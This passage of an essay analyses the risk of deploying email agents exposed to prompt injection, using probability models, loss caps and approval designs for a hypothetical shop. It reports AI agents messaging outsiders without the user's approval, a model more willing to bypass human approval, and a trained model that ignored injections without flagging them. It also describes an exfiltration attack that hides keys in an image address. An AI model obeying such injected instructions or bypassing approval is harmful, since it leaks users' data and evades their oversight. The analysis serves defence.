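The evidence is mixed on whether attackers will exploit the remaining risk. They largely ignored the weakness of industrial controllers for two decades before they began to exploit it. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against prompt injection, and that people should stop and think before deploying any. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considered prevention impossible in general but wrote that developers were getting much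 better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected to "impossible", arguing that a different kind of model might not have the flaw.

The improvement is real but hard to measure. The post cites a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model on an updated version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Some requests in the new test went to an older model, so the attacks may not explain the whole increase. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%.

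History cannot settle whether the loss exceeds the benefit, because that depends on the particular use.

The fourth premise is stronger for agents than it was for most of the older systems. Nobody could do without processors in 2018, but a shop can still answer its email without an agent, so the fact that people kept using computers after Spectre is a poor argument for deploying one. The option of doing without agents may not last, however. David C warns that developers are on a path to building generative AI into most applications, as they once did with SQL databases, and that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

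### How many attempts an attacker needs

Suppose Pat's shop is considering an email agent that reads mail from outside, can open the shop's private files, and can send messages. This agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Let *q* be the chance that one malicious email succeeds. The email fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if attempts are independent, all of *n* emails fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

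```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

If *q* is 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails succeeds 63% of the time. Reducing *q* to 0.1% lowers this to 9.5%, but sending 1,000 emails raises it back to 63%. Making the agent ten times as resistant forces the attacker to send ten times as many emails, and email costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 2.05% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its injection detector on. At that rate, 200 independent attempts per scenario should have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 18. Every attempt failed on the other 22, so persistence helped less than the formula predicts. Across many customers, this lack of independence helps the attacker, because an email that works on one agent will probably work on others like it.

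An adaptive attacker also changes *q*. Gray Swan built a stronger version of the same automated attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% without the detector, and from 0.39% to 18.21% with it. By the formula, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds with the detector would rise from about 4% to 87%. Anthropic considers this test far more permissive than real conditions because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios. Still, *q* depends partly on the attacker, which the shop does not choose.

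### What detection changes

Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be noticed. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance *d* of getting the attacker shut out for good. On any attempt, the attacker either succeeds, with probability *q*, or fails unnoticed and can try again, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). Solving for the chance of eventual success gives:

```
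q / (q + d − qd)
```

Without detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds whether *q* is 1% or 0.1%. If *d* is 10%, the chance of eventual success is 9.2% when *q* is 1% and 1.0% when *q* is 0.1%. Improving the model therefore helps much more when someone is watching for failures. David C recommends logging the agent's tool calls and responding to failed ones, because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

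The calculation underestimates the risk if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Someone who buys the same agent can refine an email in private and send Pat only the finished version. A banned attacker can also return with a new address.

Training a model to resist injections can even make it worse at detecting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an open Llama model with a version that had this training. They asked both to summarize emails containing 4,300 human-written injections and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent the email the attackers wanted, but the original flagged 89.8% of the injections and the trained version flagged 54.6%. The trained version seems to have learned to ignore the attacks without reporting them.

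### Lowering the rate or capping the loss

Suppose the theft of all the shop's files would cost $200,000, and only the first theft each year counts. With 100 malicious emails a year, the expected loss is about $127,000 if *q* is 1% and $19,000 if *q* is 0.1%. With 1,000 emails, the more resistant agent's expected loss rises to $126,000.

Suppose Pat instead lets the agent open only the current month's delivery notes, whose theft would cost $5,000. Even with *q* at 1%, the expected loss from 100 emails is about $3,200. Pat can lose at most $5,000, whatever the value of *q*.

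An O'Reilly article makes the same point: "the injection isn't the breach; the action is." It says most companies focus on the injection, by filtering what the agent reads and telling it to ignore conflicting instructions.

Anderson gave a statistical reason to doubt that testing alone can protect a complex system. If a product has a million bugs, an attacker finds one, and a defender finds 100,000, the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. Anderson saw two possible solutions, which also apply to agents. One change might remove many bugs at once, or the part that security depends on might be small enough to check thoroughly. A monitor that blocks tool calls is small enough for this, unlike a language model.

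A cap has to limit total losses. A $50 limit on each refund still allows $500,000 in losses if the agent can issue 10,000 refunds. A cap on each customer's loss doesn't protect the vendor either. If one email works against 10,000 shops and each loses $5,000, the total is $50 million. Anderson and Moore say insurers find some computer risks unattractive partly because a shared weakness like this can lead many customers to claim at once.

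### Three versions of the agent

**An agent that cannot send** reads mail and files and shows Pat a summary or a draft. The restriction has to cover every route by which data can leave, including some that don't look like sending. In the attack Schneier described in 2025, a document contained instructions for an AI to search a Google Drive account for access keys and add them to the address of an image. Loading the image sent the keys to the attacker's server. An agent without an email tool could leak data the same way if its summaries can load images. An attacker can still make a summary misleading after those routes are closed.

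Approving the exact message protects the user much more than approving use of the sending tool. Dongol analyzed an agent that needs the user's permission to use that tool. After the user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, an injected instruction can use up the permission by sending private data to the attacker, and the real reply never goes out. If the user approves the exact message instead, the monitor blocks anything else.

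A small leak remains if the attacker can time the agent's steps. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call is allowed and the agent sends the reply one step early. The attacker learns only whether the two match, which matters little for an account number but could matter if the secret is "yes" or "no".

Exact approval also requires Pat to see the exact message. Invisible characters like those in the October invoice emails could hide an account number in a reply that looks harmless, so the software should remove them before showing Pat the draft. The software should also enforce the approval outside the model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and more likely to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

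**Full autonomy.** The agent decides what to send and sends it. Dongol's guarantees don't cover such an agent, and it can overstep even when no one is attacking it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents messages in which a colleague asked for a permitted internal task and also for a message to an outsider, which the agent's user had not approved. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider about two thirds of the time, GPT-5.4 about a third, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 fell to 12%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped writing to the outsider. Pat should state the rule, but a monitor that enforces it would be safer.

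To compare the versions with invented figures, suppose full autonomy saves the shop $20,000 a year in staff time, exact approval saves $15,000 and drafts alone save $8,000. Suppose also that *q* is 0.1% and that Pat fails to notice one bad message in ten and approves it. A fourth option, full autonomy with access only to the delivery notes, saves only $14,000 because the agent can answer fewer questions.

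| Version | Net benefit with 100 attacks a year | With 1,000 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No sending | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Exact approval | $13,000 | −$4,000 |
| Full autonomy, all files | $1,000 | −$106,000 |
| Full autonomy, delivery notes only | $13,500 | $10,800 |

Capping the loss gives the best result in both columns. Exact approval is nearly as good when attacks are rare, but worse than not sending at all when they are common. Different assumptions would change this order. For example, if Pat's customers mostly ask about old orders, an agent limited to this month's delivery notes might save almost nothing.

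A ruinous loss is also possible even when the average result looks good. With 100 attacks a year, full autonomy appears to leave the shop $1,000 ahead, but each year there is a 9.5% chance of losing $200,000, which might close the business. David C's test, which is whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk, suits this decision better. If it can't, the job may be a poor use of a language model. For Pat's shop, full autonomy with access to all the files fails the test.

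A law firm whose files would cost $5 million to lose fails this test sooner. Even with exact approval and only 100 attacks, its expected loss is about $50,000 a year, more than three times the $15,000 saved. The firm should use the agent without the sending tool or not give it those files. Removing the sending tool is not enough where a misleading summary could kill someone. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, concludes that agents are not fit for safety-critical and national security uses because developers cannot remove the flaw from the model. David C's test would probably also rule out agents that act on their own in those settings.

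### Where each analogy fails

The older cases are an imperfect guide to prompt injection. A Spectre attack reads data slowly and often needs tuning for one processor, while a prompt injection can be written in plain English and can make an agent act. Sender checks let a mail server verify that a domain authorized a message, but an authentic message can still fool an agent. Office can identify the macros in a file and refuse to run them, but nobody can reliably mark which sentences in an email a model will treat as an instruction.

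Agents have some advantages over industrial controllers and voting systems. A developer can replace a model for every customer overnight, while a water utility may keep a controller for 30 years, so systems already in use should be less of an obstacle with agents. A company can also log everything its agent does and reverse some of it, whereas ballot secrecy prevents officials from correcting votes.

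The two remaining cases of stopping are weaker guides for deploying an agent. Critics of Apple's scanner mainly feared that governments would add to the list of images, not that a stranger would trick the software. Flash had a replacement, just as SQL injection had a fix, but general-purpose agents have neither.

### Releasing early to learn

Developers learn from how people use their agents, which is a serious argument for releasing agents before they are secure. In Anthropic's later tests, the safeguards from the preview of Claude for Chrome lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 by less than half a percentage point. The safeguards Anthropic developed after the preview stopped most of the remaining attacks. Anthropic might have made some of that progress through internal testing alone, but real users bring tasks and websites that internal testers would not think of.

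Anderson and Moore cite research showing that the rate of newly reported flaws in the unchanged core of the FreeBSD operating system fell over six years. They also cite a study that found publishing flaws made vendors fix them faster, although attacks increased at first.

However, the vendor gains most of this knowledge while early customers bear many of the losses, as in Anderson's problem of Alice and Bob. A trial with no detected attacks can also give false reassurance, as the reviewers of SERVE warned.

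A restricted release avoids much of this. If Pat's agent can't send mail, its monitor can still record every attempt to send. After six months, Pat would have some idea of how many malicious emails arrive and how often the model obeys them, without losing any files. The count would probably be too low, because criminals have little reason to refine an attack on an agent that can't send them anything.
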